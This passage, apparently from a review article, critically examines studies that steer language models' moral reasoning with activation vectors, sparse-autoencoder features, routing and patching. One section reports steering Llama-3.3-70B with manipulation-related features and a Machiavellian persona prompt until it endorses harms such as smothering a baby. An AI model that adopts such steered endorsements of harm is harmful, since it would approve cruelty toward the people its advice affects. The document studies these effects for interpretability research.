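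To build a Kantian vector, the researchers gave a model 64 moral situations twice, once with an instruction to apply Kantian deontology and once with a neutral instruction to give a decision and its reasons. They took the hidden states at the last token after layer 20 and subtracted those for the neutral instruction from those for the Kantian one. They built a utilitarian vector in the same way. They used three methods to turn the differences into a vector, one of which was a simple average. With separate versions for different samples and prompt layouts, they had 48 vectors per model. They then added the vectors at the end of the prompt and at every token the model wrote.

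Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every response for both frameworks. It gave 0 to 2 points each for using the framework's standard, applying it to the situation and supporting the conclusion with it, and no points for only naming the framework. Dividing each framework's total by six gives a Kantian score $Y_K$ and a utilitarian score $Y_U$, both between 0 and 1.

Xu and Sun define the selectivity of an intervention toward Kantian reasoning as the change in the Kantian score minus the change in the utilitarian score. In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's ordinary answer scored 0.83 on both frameworks. When the researchers prompted it to reason as a Kantian, the Kantian score rose to 1.00 and the utilitarian score fell to 0.00, for a selectivity of 0.17 + 0.83 = 1.00. When they instead added either the Kantian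 or the utilitarian vector, both scores stayed at 0.83.

The *competing-target test* uses the vector for the rival framework as the control. If $Y_K(v_U)$ is the Kantian score under the utilitarian vector, and so on, the average specificity of the two vectors is

$$\overline{\text{Spec}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U) + Y_U(v_U) - Y_U(v_K)\,\big]$$

A random control isn't enough to show that a vector is specific. Suppose the Kantian and utilitarian vectors only make a model discuss ethics more, and each raises both the Kantian and utilitarian scores by 0.2, while random vectors change neither. The Kantian vector would beat the random ones by 0.2 on the Kantian score and look successful. But the utilitarian vector would raise the Kantian score by the same amount, so the average specificity would be zero.

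Xu and Sun set the smallest useful difference at half a point on the six-point scale, or 1/12 (about 0.083). They tested whether the specificity was reliably below that value, rather than treating a nonsignificant result as proof of no effect. On the first eight test situations, it was reliably below 1/12 for all three methods at both strengths in every model. They then tested the averaged vectors at the higher strength on 24 more situations. The table gives the results for all 32 situations.

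| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of naming the framework in the prompt | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Average specificity of the vectors | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Upper 95% bound on that specificity | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Vector pairs that gave identical responses | 5% | 8% | 33% |

The last row doesn't depend on any scoring model. When the two vectors produce the same text word for word, the reasoning in it is also the same. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these matching responses differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the answer in the same way. In Qwen, most were the same as the unsteered response, which suggests that steering was often too weak to change the output.

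### What the two vectors share

The two vectors point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 in OLMo and 0.90 in the other two models. One can split them into a shared part $s$ and a difference $d$:

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d, \qquad \frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2} = \frac{1 - \cos(v_K, v_U)}{2}$$

When the directions for Kant and utilitarianism have a cosine of 0.90, the part that differs makes up 5% of their squared length, rising to 7.5% at a cosine of 0.85. The rest, which they share, was closer to the effect of asking the model to apply an unnamed ethical framework than to the effect of adding a paragraph of unrelated text. Three other ethical theories also shared it, and asking for an economic or legal perspective produced something similar. Xu and Sun conclude that this shared part mostly encodes the request to apply a framework, regardless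 of which one.

Subtracting one vector from the other cancels the shared part. At its natural length, the resulting direction had only about a tenth of the selectivity of prompting, no more than a random direction. At four times that length, it reached 19% to 43% of prompting's selectivity, compared with at most 13% for a random direction of similar length. So these models do have a direction that separates Kantian from utilitarian reasoning and has some control over what they write, but it is only a small part of the vectors named after the two frameworks.

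The vectors might also have failed because Xu and Sun applied them too weakly. In the main experiment, the largest shift they applied was only a sixth to a half the size of the average difference that the instructions produced. So they also tried the averaged vectors at full length and at twice that length. The effects of a Kantian and a utilitarian vector then differed by more than 1/12 only in OLMo, where both lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one by more. But several results at the higher strengths are undetermined, meaning that the data don't rule out a useful difference. The claim that the vectors are interchangeable is therefore best supported at the lower strengths.

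A further experiment suggests why steering at the last token does so little. The researchers replaced the state of the final prompt token at every layer with its state under the Kantian or the utilitarian instruction. This gave the model the right probabilities for its first word, but the rest of the response recovered at most 2% of the selectivity that prompting achieves. When the instruction is in the prompt, attention heads can attend to its tokens throughout the response, and the state of a single token can't replace them.

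The method can succeed for other pairs of concepts. Xu and Sun built vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tone in the same way, and these were much less alike, with cosines of 0.2 to 0.5. At twice their natural length, their average specificity was 0.22 to 0.28. The failure of the ethical vectors is more meaningful because other vectors can pass the same test.

The scores are the weakest part of the study. Scoring with a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same two results: the averaged vectors fell below the margin, and prompting worked. But its Kantian scores for individual responses correlated with the first model's at only 0.22 to 0.34, and no people checked either set of scores. The scores also measure the reasons a model writes down, not its verdict, so a vector could change the model's verdict on pushing someone off the bridge without changing how Kantian its explanation sounds.

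This also limits what the study implies for Shi's framing direction. Xu and Sun object that Shi had no competing framing as a control, but Shi compared rule-framed questions directly with consequence-framed ones, so the effect of asking the model to apply some framework should largely cancel out, as it does in $d$. The outcome measure is still a problem. Shi recorded only how acceptable the model found each act, and we can't tell from a change in that number whether a rule or a result produced it.

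An ICML 2026 abstract, *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, reports a similar pattern in 13 open-weight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each of six moral systems had its own direction, but the researchers could substitute one direction for another when they intervened, with results that varied by target. The abstract attributes this to a small set of shared dimensions for endorsement. That would fit Shi's main results, in which the framing direction made the model more approving in general. Probes can also transfer unevenly in a model where the directions have interchangeable effects, because a probe can detect a difference that later layers hardly use.

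### Routing toward "utilitarianism" or "deontology"

*Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) reports much more precise control. Its method, *convergent-divergent routing*, looks for places in the network where processing for the two frameworks separates and blocks one of the branches, instead of adding one vector for a framework. The method was tested on everyday dilemmas from Reddit, using three older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Yi-1.5-6B-Chat.

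They first trained probes on the output of each attention head, using the deontology and utilitarianism sets of ETHICS, and selected the heads whose probes predicted the labels of both sets (the shared heads). They then searched each layer's MLP for units that respond to the output vector for the first token of "deontology" or of "utilitarianism". A branch point is a layer that contains some shared heads and where the two sets of units differ. To favour utilitarianism, they recomputed the units found only for deontology as if the shared heads had output nothing, and left the other units unchanged.

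Both selection steps are less specific than they sound. The utilitarianism labels again record whether situation A or situation B is more pleasant, so a head that predicts both sets of labels may only help choose an answer. The threshold counts any layer as a branch point unless its two sets of units are identical.

To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues had the model begin its justification with "From a" and compared the probabilities of the next token:

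$$U = \frac{p(\text{utilitarianism})}{p(\text{utilitarianism}) + p(\text{deontology})}$$

In practice, they used the first token of each word. The table shows the average of $U$ over the test dilemmas.

| Model | No intervention | Deontology units blocked | Utilitarianism units blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 58% | 89% | 16% |

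Yuan and colleagues report in their abstract that blocking alone increases reasoning in the target framework. This holds for Llama and Yi in both directions, but in Vicuna, blocking deontology lowered the share of "utilitarianism" by 20 points compared with the unmodified model. The researchers describe this as a milder response, although it is the opposite of the effect reported in the abstract.

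They then added a method for setting intermediate levels. From hidden states recorded under the two kinds of blocking, they computed a utilitarian direction $\hat{u}$ and a deontological direction $\hat{d}$ at each branch point. If a user wants weights $\alpha_U$ and $\alpha_D$, which sum to 1, the method makes the smallest change to the hidden state $h$ that satisfies

$$k\,(\hat{d} - \hat{u}) \cdot (h + \Delta h) = \log\frac{\alpha_D}{\alpha_U}$$

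where $k$ is a scaling factor. This avoids choosing a steering strength by trial and error. In Llama, the measured share was within five percentage points of the requested one at all eleven levels tested, and on average within 2.2. Vicuna deviated by up to 14 points, even with blocking as a first stage to push it toward the right half of the scale. Performance on general benchmarks mostly stayed about the same.

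One strength of $U$ is that it doesn't change if an intervention makes both words ten times as likely, so a general push toward ethical language can't count as success. The method would easily pass a competing-target test based on $U$, since the values for the two kinds of blocking differ by 64 percentage points in Llama, 46 in Vicuna and 73 in Yi. But the utilitarian setting in Vicuna would fail a test that also required each intervention to beat the unmodified model.

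But passing would only show control over which word the model writes, because Yuan and colleagues used the same two words to select the units and to measure the result. Blocking units that respond to "deontology" can make that word less likely without changing how the model weighs a duty against a benefit. Xu and Sun's test scores the two frameworks separately and gives no credit for naming them. $U$ is a single number based on those names, so it can't replace those scores.

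Yuan and colleagues had people read 100 outputs from each of two models and judge whether the justification matched the perspective named at the start. It did in 81% of cases for Llama and 85% for Vicuna. The justifications are therefore not arbitrary, but they could match this often even if the intervention affected only the opening label. Once the model has written "From a utilitarian perspective", that phrase is part of its input, and an ordinary continuation would give utilitarian reasons. The readers could also see the label, which may have made vague justifications seem to fit.

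Xu and Sun found that their direction between the two frameworks had about a tenth of the selectivity of prompting. They treat it as comparable to the directions in *Where Paths Split*, but their test does not replicate that paper, because they computed the direction differently, added it at one layer and did not block any units. No one has yet tested whether routing changes the reasons a model gives as well as the framework it names. One could test this by having the model start each answer with neutral words such as "I think", intervening as before, and scoring the full response for both frameworks.

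## Steering models' choices in moral dilemmas

A model's reasoning can switch from duties to consequences while its recommendation stays the same. In *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, Tlaie (2024) steered Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, as it answered a dilemma about whether to report a criminal parent. The method shifts the model's activations toward those for one sentence and away from those for another. Here, one sentence stated that only moral duties matter and the other that only consequences do. Tlaie steered each of the 18 layers in turn, sampled five answers per layer, and had GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus classify the answers by school of ethics.

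Steering made the reasoning more Kantian or more utilitarian, as intended. But in the example that Tlaie prints, the unsteered model and both steered versions recommend reporting the parent. The experiment covers a single dilemma and compares the method with an older steering method, so it is evidence about explanations more than about choices. Later work found that vectors for the two frameworks are largely interchangeable, which is a reason for caution about the explanations too. However, Tlaie's method steers toward one sentence and away from another, which should cancel much of what the two share.

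### Agreement with harmful statements

In 2025, members of a project that grew out of a hackathon steered the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.3 with sparse autoencoder features that respond to words such as "moral" and "altruism". The models rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 7. Some statements were about harming one person for the greater good, and others were about helping everyone impartially. Both models mostly rejected the harm, and steering changed those ratings less than the ratings for impartial help. Llama 3.3 was harder to steer than Llama 3.1. The features' labels predicted their effects poorly.

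The team suggested that Llama 3.3 had more deeply embedded principles. But the model was also more confident in its answers, and confidence alone can make a model seem resistant to steering, because the same change in log-odds hardly moves a probability that starts near zero.

The team then inverted the statements. For example, a statement that it is permissible to humiliate someone to stop him from harming countless innocents became one that it is necessary to risk the harm rather than humiliate him. These contradict each other under the usual logic of obligation, in which an act is permissible exactly when refraining from it is not required. Yet Llama 3.3 tended to disagree with both, which suggests that it leans toward disagreeing rather than following a fixed rule against harm. Responses to the inverted statements were also easier to steer. The original and inverted statements concern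 the same choice and differ only in which option they endorse, so the inversion does not compare acting with not acting.

### Antisocial features in Llama 3.3

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) looked for features behind the "Dark Triad", psychologists' name for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They had Llama-3.3-70B respond to 140 questionnaire items, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one, and selected three sparse autoencoder features that were much more active in the manipulative responses. The features' labels are manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting without consequences. Berg and Lulla then strengthened all three features while the model gave harmful options in ten moral dilemmas a rating from 1 to 5.

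Each dilemma has two versions, one in which the harm does little good and one in which the same harm does a lot. For example, a time traveller can kill a petty criminal in one version and Hitler in the other. Berg and Lulla collected five ratings per version and count a rating of 4 or 5 as endorsing the harm.

The dilemmas come from a method called *process dissociation*, which psychologists use to separate sensitivity to benefits from a general rejection of harm. If $R_{\text{low}}$ and $R_{\text{high}}$ are the shares of cases in which someone rejects a harm that does little or a lot of good, then

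$$U = R_{\text{low}} - R_{\text{high}}, \qquad D = \frac{R_{\text{high}}}{1 - U}$$

$U$ is high if the benefit makes a large difference to the answer, and $D$ is high if the person rejects harm whatever the benefit. The last two columns of the table show the values these formulas give for Berg and Lulla's rates.

| Condition | Harm endorsed, little benefit | Harm endorsed, large benefit | $U$ | $D$ |
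|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20% | 20% | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Three features, +0.2 | 18% | 40% | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Three features, +0.4 | 48% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Three features, −0.4 | 40% | 36% | −0.04 | 0.62 |
| Features chosen by label, +0.4 | 46% | 56% | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Prompt to be Machiavellian | 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.56 |

At full strength, steering sharply lowered $D$ and left $U$ near zero. The steered model rejected harm less often, but its verdicts depended hardly any more on what the harm would achieve, so steering did not make it judge actions by their outcomes. Weaker steering seems to have made the benefit matter more, but each dilemma accounts for ten percentage points, so about two dilemmas could have produced that result.

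The other conditions make it doubtful that the rise has much to do with these particular features. Weakening them made the model reject harm less often, when it should have done the reverse. Features chosen by searching for labels such as "narcissistic" raised the harm rates about as much, although they had no measurable effect on a separate test of 12 everyday situations. Perhaps almost any strong steering makes Llama's answers to these dilemmas less firm. Steering with random features at the same strength would test this, but none of the six conditions did that.

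### Why some dilemmas did not move

Five of the ten dilemmas reportedly kept ratings of 1 or 2 whatever steering the researchers applied. These were killing someone to prevent future crimes, swerving a car into pedestrians, a harsh interrogation, giving drugs with lethal side effects, and testing on animals. Three others flipped from rejection to endorsement at full steering strength. In these, someone exploits a child for the family's sake, smothers a baby to avoid being caught, or keeps a sexually transmitted disease secret from a partner. The last two, about abortion and a shooting at a border, already had ratings of at least 4 without steering.

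Berg and Lulla call the five stable dilemmas trolley-type trade-offs. They say the other three flipped because the harm in them directly benefits the person who causes it. The Machiavellian prompt offers some support for this, since a selfish character has little reason to harm someone for the general good. The prompt raised the average score on the 12 everyday situations from 1.38 to 4.83 out of 5, yet the model still rejected harm in at least half of the dilemma cases.

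The grouping is loose, though. Of the five stable dilemmas, only the one with the car looks much like a trolley case. In one version of the sensitive dilemma about a child, the child works to feed a hungry family, so the harm doesn't only serve whoever imposes it. The distinction between means and side effects doesn't fit the split either. The deaths from the drugs are side effects and the pain of an interrogation is a means, but both dilemmas were stable.

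A floor effect is a simpler explanation. The model printed a single digit, so it could become less sure of an answer well below 4 without the answer crossing that threshold. Berg and Lulla also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds between any two answers and so makes unlikely ones rarer. Suppose steering raises the probability of a harmful rating from near zero to 20%. At that temperature, the model would give the rating only about 6% of the time, and roughly three times out of four, none of five samples would contain it.

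The results for everyday situations are similar. Llama's ratings for letting a colleague take the blame and for hiding a car's defect from a buyer started at 1.00, the bottom of the scale, and stayed there. Its ratings for claiming credit for a team's work and for retaliating after an insult started at 2.00 and rose to 4.00 and 3.40 respectively. Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception depend on separate pathways. The starting points could explain much of the difference, but not all of it, because the rating for ignoring bullying also started at 1.00 and rose to 2.00 when the researchers strengthened one of the features alone. Recording the probability of each digit would show whether steering had affected the ratings that appeared not to change.

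The immunity may not be complete. If five dilemmas never reached a rating of 4, the model could have endorsed harm in at most 50% of the high-benefit cases, but it endorsed harm in 56% with the features chosen by label. Either at least one of the five did reach a 4, or enough ratings were missing to change the percentage.

Researchers could easily vary both who gains and how firm the model's initial choice is. They could rewrite the car case so that the driver saves himself, and the smothering case so that only strangers survive. If the self-interest explanation is right, the two cases should swap groups.

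### Steering the effect of context

People judge an act differently depending on who benefits and how vividly they picture the suffering. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether models do the same and whether steering can control this sensitivity. In one scenario, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers had GPT-4o add three kinds of context, which spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family.

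Across 22 models, the added context usually made breaking the moral rule 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. On average, the models responded most to spelled-out benefits. In a survey of 132 people, family ties had the largest effect and spelled-out benefits the smallest.

Sauter and Schirmer then steered Llama-3.1-8B. For each scenario, they subtracted the hidden state for the original version from the hidden state for the version with context. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to pairs where the context had made rule-breaking more likely. On 32 held-out scenarios, adding the resulting vector increased the measured effect of context, while subtracting it reduced the effect to zero and then made it negative. Steering lowered scores on general benchmarks by one to three percentage points.

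Whether the vector controls sensitivity to context is less clear. In the main test, the researchers steered only the version with context. If $p_\alpha$ is the probability of breaking the rule at steering strength $\alpha$, $x$ the original scenario and $v(x)$ the version with context, their measure and a measure of sensitivity under steering are

$$\text{measured} = p_\alpha(v(x)) - p_0(x), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = p_\alpha(v(x)) - p_\alpha(x)$$

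Suppose the probability of breaking a rule is 20% without context and 30% with it, and a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of breaking any rule. Adding the vector would raise these probabilities to 40% and 54%. The measured effect, which compares the steered version with context to the unsteered version without it, would rise from 10 to 34 points. The gap between the two steered versions would grow only to 13 points, and in log-odds it would not change. Subtracting the vector would lower the probability with context to 14%, for a measured effect of −6 points.

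A vector for general willingness to break rules would produce the reported pattern, including the fall below zero. If steering only removed the influence of context, the effect should level off at zero. The weighting makes the rule-breaking explanation more likely, because it gives more weight to pairs in which the model was about to give a more rule-breaking answer. Sauter and Schirmer also use the vector on the original scenarios to simulate the context. Scoring both versions of each scenario under the same steering would show whether any change in sensitivity remains.

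The hostage scenario is also ambiguous because breaking the rule requires killing the leader, while keeping it only requires refusing to. A vector could therefore make the killing more likely by favouring either rule-breaking or action in general. The researchers acknowledge that they have no controls with morally irrelevant changes, which could help to separate these possibilities.

### Stable and drifting reasoning

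When a model reasons in several steps, it may appeal to duties in one and to consequences in the next. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason about moral questions in four steps and used another model to score each step for five ethical frameworks. The dominant framework changed in 55% to 58% of transitions from one step to the next.

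One study steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B using the average hidden state for reasoning that kept to one moral framework minus the average for reasoning that switched frameworks. It then compared the accuracy of the two kinds of reasoning against benchmark labels. Steering increased the consistent reasoning's lead from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen, but in Llama a lead of 1.3 points became a deficit of 0.2.

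Both changes are too small to interpret. With about 200 consistent and 300 drifting examples per model, the standard error of each gap is around 4.5 points, so even the unsteered gaps could be zero. The researchers also warn that the comparison is unreliable because the steered models ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones. Accuracy is an especially strange measure for Qwen, which chose the moral action in 49.9% of cases on one of the three benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%.

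The difference in robustness was larger. Attempts to persuade the model changed its judgment 88.3% of the time when its reasoning had drifted, compared with 68.3% when its reasoning had been consistent. Most of this gap came from an argument from consequences, which changed the judgment in 80% of cases with drifting reasoning and 40% with consistent reasoning. But the sample was only 40 pieces of reasoning, each with three attempts, and the reported *p*-value of 0.015 treats all 120 attempts as independent. The comparison also can't show that drift made the model easier to persuade, because hard cases might cause both.

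### A direction from past deeds

*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far that one direction can move choices both ways. A model plays a character, such as Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. The prompt first describes something good, neutral or bad that the character once did in an unrelated matter. The test uses 120 sets of these histories and 120 decisions, and rotates the answer labels so that a preference for one letter can't affect the result.

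The histories alone affected the probability of the moral choice in most of the eight models, which have 1 to 9 billion parameters. Replacing a bad history with a good one raised this probability by 15.4 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B, but by only 0.1 in OLMo 2 1B. Good histories usually had a larger effect than bad ones.

To get a steering direction, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state after a neutral history from the average after a good one. They then added or subtracted this direction at every token of prompts with neutral histories, scaled to about 10% of the usual hidden-state size. Adding it raised the probability of the moral choice by up to 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16.4. The log-odds moved as intended in all 16 combinations of model and sign.

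In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the direction multiplied the odds of the moral choice by about 12 but raised its probability by only 0.8 percentage points, presumably because the model already made that choice almost every time. Counting printed answers, as Berg and Lulla did, would probably have made this model look immune to steering.

To check whether the direction depends on particular kinds of decision, the researchers computed it without one area, such as honesty, and then tested it on that area. Adding and subtracting the direction both had the intended effect in seven of the eight models. The original direction also moved choices both ways on 200 items from another collection, *Moral Stories*, in five models when measured by probability and in six when measured by log-odds.

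To control for general pleasantness, La Cava and Tagarelli computed a second direction from favourable events that had nothing to do with morality. The moral direction had the larger intended effect in 14 of the 16 combinations when measured by probability, and in 15 when measured by log-odds. This control is more demanding than a random direction, but they applied it at the layer they had chosen for the moral direction. One criterion for that choice was that moral histories should matter more there than pleasant ones, so the pleasant direction might have done better at a layer chosen for it.

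The direction could encode how good Alex's past conduct was, or it could encode the kind of character the model should play. The shift away from immorality in Zou and colleagues' work may likewise have led the model to play a better-behaved character. When La Cava and Tagarelli attributed the same history to a different person, its effect shrank in four models, which suggests that it matters who acted. But the other person's history still shifted choices in three models, where some of the effect may come from the moral tone of the text.

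The moral option in the €30 case is also the generous one, so a direction for generosity would have the same effect. Decisions with no morally better option could distinguish between the two explanations. If the direction makes Alex order a larger pot of tea for the table as readily as it makes him return the money, it isn't specifically about moral choices. A general push toward action is a less plausible explanation, because the best and worst options in another of the researchers' decisions are both actions. In that case, someone finds a wallet and can return the money (the best option), leave it alone (the neutral one) or take it (the worst).

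### Neurons active on trolley prompts

Another way to find a target for steering is to observe which neurons are active when a model answers trolley problems. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* using Transluce, a platform that lists unusually active neurons with automatically written descriptions of what each responds to. They gave the model 54 moral prompts, 31 of which were trolley cases with five lives against one. Of these trolley cases, 15 varied how the bystander could divert the trolley, for example with a lever, a bribe or a demolition charge, and the other 16 varied who the people were.

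The researchers counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word such as "moral", "harm" or "justice", with some exclusions that they checked by hand. These neurons made up about 5% of the list for every kind of prompt. But the most active one ranked higher in the trolley cases, with a median rank of 3, compared with 9 for the other moral prompts. Changing the mechanism or the people made no detectable difference to this ranking.

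The model recommended intervening in 19 of the 31 trolley cases, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in the other 11. Each prompt has only one answer, so the results don't show how stable these verdicts are. The verdicts and the neurons also come from separate runs, and so from different answers.

Dasdan and colleagues changed nothing inside the model, and they do not claim that the ethics-related neurons produce the verdicts. The platform combined activity on the prompt with activity on the model's response, so a neuron that responds to "harm" could rank high because the model had just written that word. The comparison prompts also all concern moral questions, so the ranking might reflect danger, death or a forced choice. A trolley prompt with an empty side track would be a useful additional comparison.

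A researcher could silence the top ethics-related neurons on the list and measure the log-odds of pulling the lever, both when someone is on the side track and when nobody is. If those neurons lower the log-odds because pulling the lever would kill someone, silencing them should raise the log-odds only when someone is on the side track. A null result would be hard to interpret, since Griffiths and Musolesi found that removing "agent neurons" had less effect in larger models, where other neurons may carry the same information.

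### Harmful acts, harmless acts and omissions

None of the steering experiments here includes all the cases needed to test whether an intervention changes judgments of harmful acts more than judgments of harmful omissions and harmless acts (the interaction test). The table shows how much of this test each experiment covers.

| Study | What the researchers compared steering with | Did choices move? | Cases that would help most |
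|---|---|---|---|
| Tlaie | The opposite framework and an older method | Not in the printed example | More dilemmas, with the choice scored |
| Berg and Lulla | Reversed features, features chosen by label, a persona prompt | Yes, in at least three of ten dilemmas | The same acts without a victim |
| Sauter and Schirmer | System prompts | Yes, toward and away from breaking the rule | Both versions under the same steering, and harmless acts |
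| Huang and colleagues | The unsteered model at higher precision | Only a small change in an accuracy gap | Matched dilemmas at equal precision |
| La Cava and Tagarelli | A direction from pleasant events | Yes, both ways in most models | Choices with no moral ranking |

Berg and Lulla come closest to a crossed design, but the two versions of their dilemmas differ in how much benefit the harm brings. At full steering strength, endorsement rose by 28 points when the benefit was small and by 30 when it was large, so the effect hardly depended on the outcome. This comparison does not test whether acting matters. The dilemmas that flipped include smothering a baby, which is an act, and hiding a disease from a partner, which is mostly a failure to tell. This is weak evidence that the effect is not limited to acts, because the two dilemmas also differ in almost everything else.

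Steering studies could in principle include neutral cases. Dasdan and colleagues mention an earlier study by Liga and Yu, who steered the normative stance of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used neutral prompts to calibrate how specific the effect was. A study could go further by crossing acts with omissions, or means with side effects. A single arXiv query found no steering study with either design, but one query is too narrow a search to conclude that none exists.

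The scenarios by Fränken and colleagues could supply much of the material for a steering experiment. They independently vary whether a harm is a means or a side effect and whether it results from action or omission. When GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, it could not reliably keep means and side effects apart, so Fränken and colleagues generated those causal structures first, under human supervision, and derived the other versions from them. Anyone who steers a model on these scenarios should also check that it can tell the structures apart before drawing conclusions from its verdicts. The experiment would also need harmless versions of the scenarios and versions with more serious harms.

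The paired frames by Lee and colleagues change which outcome requires action. Asking a model to imagine that change increased omission bias, but activation patching could make the change without the extra reasoning. A researcher would copy the hidden states at the tokens that describe what the friend is doing, from the frame in which he is about to kill the deer into the frame in which he waits for an instruction.

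If the model's verdict depends on who has to act, the patch should shift its preference between the two outcomes toward the preference it shows in the source frame, even when the question is worded so that "yes" means not acting.
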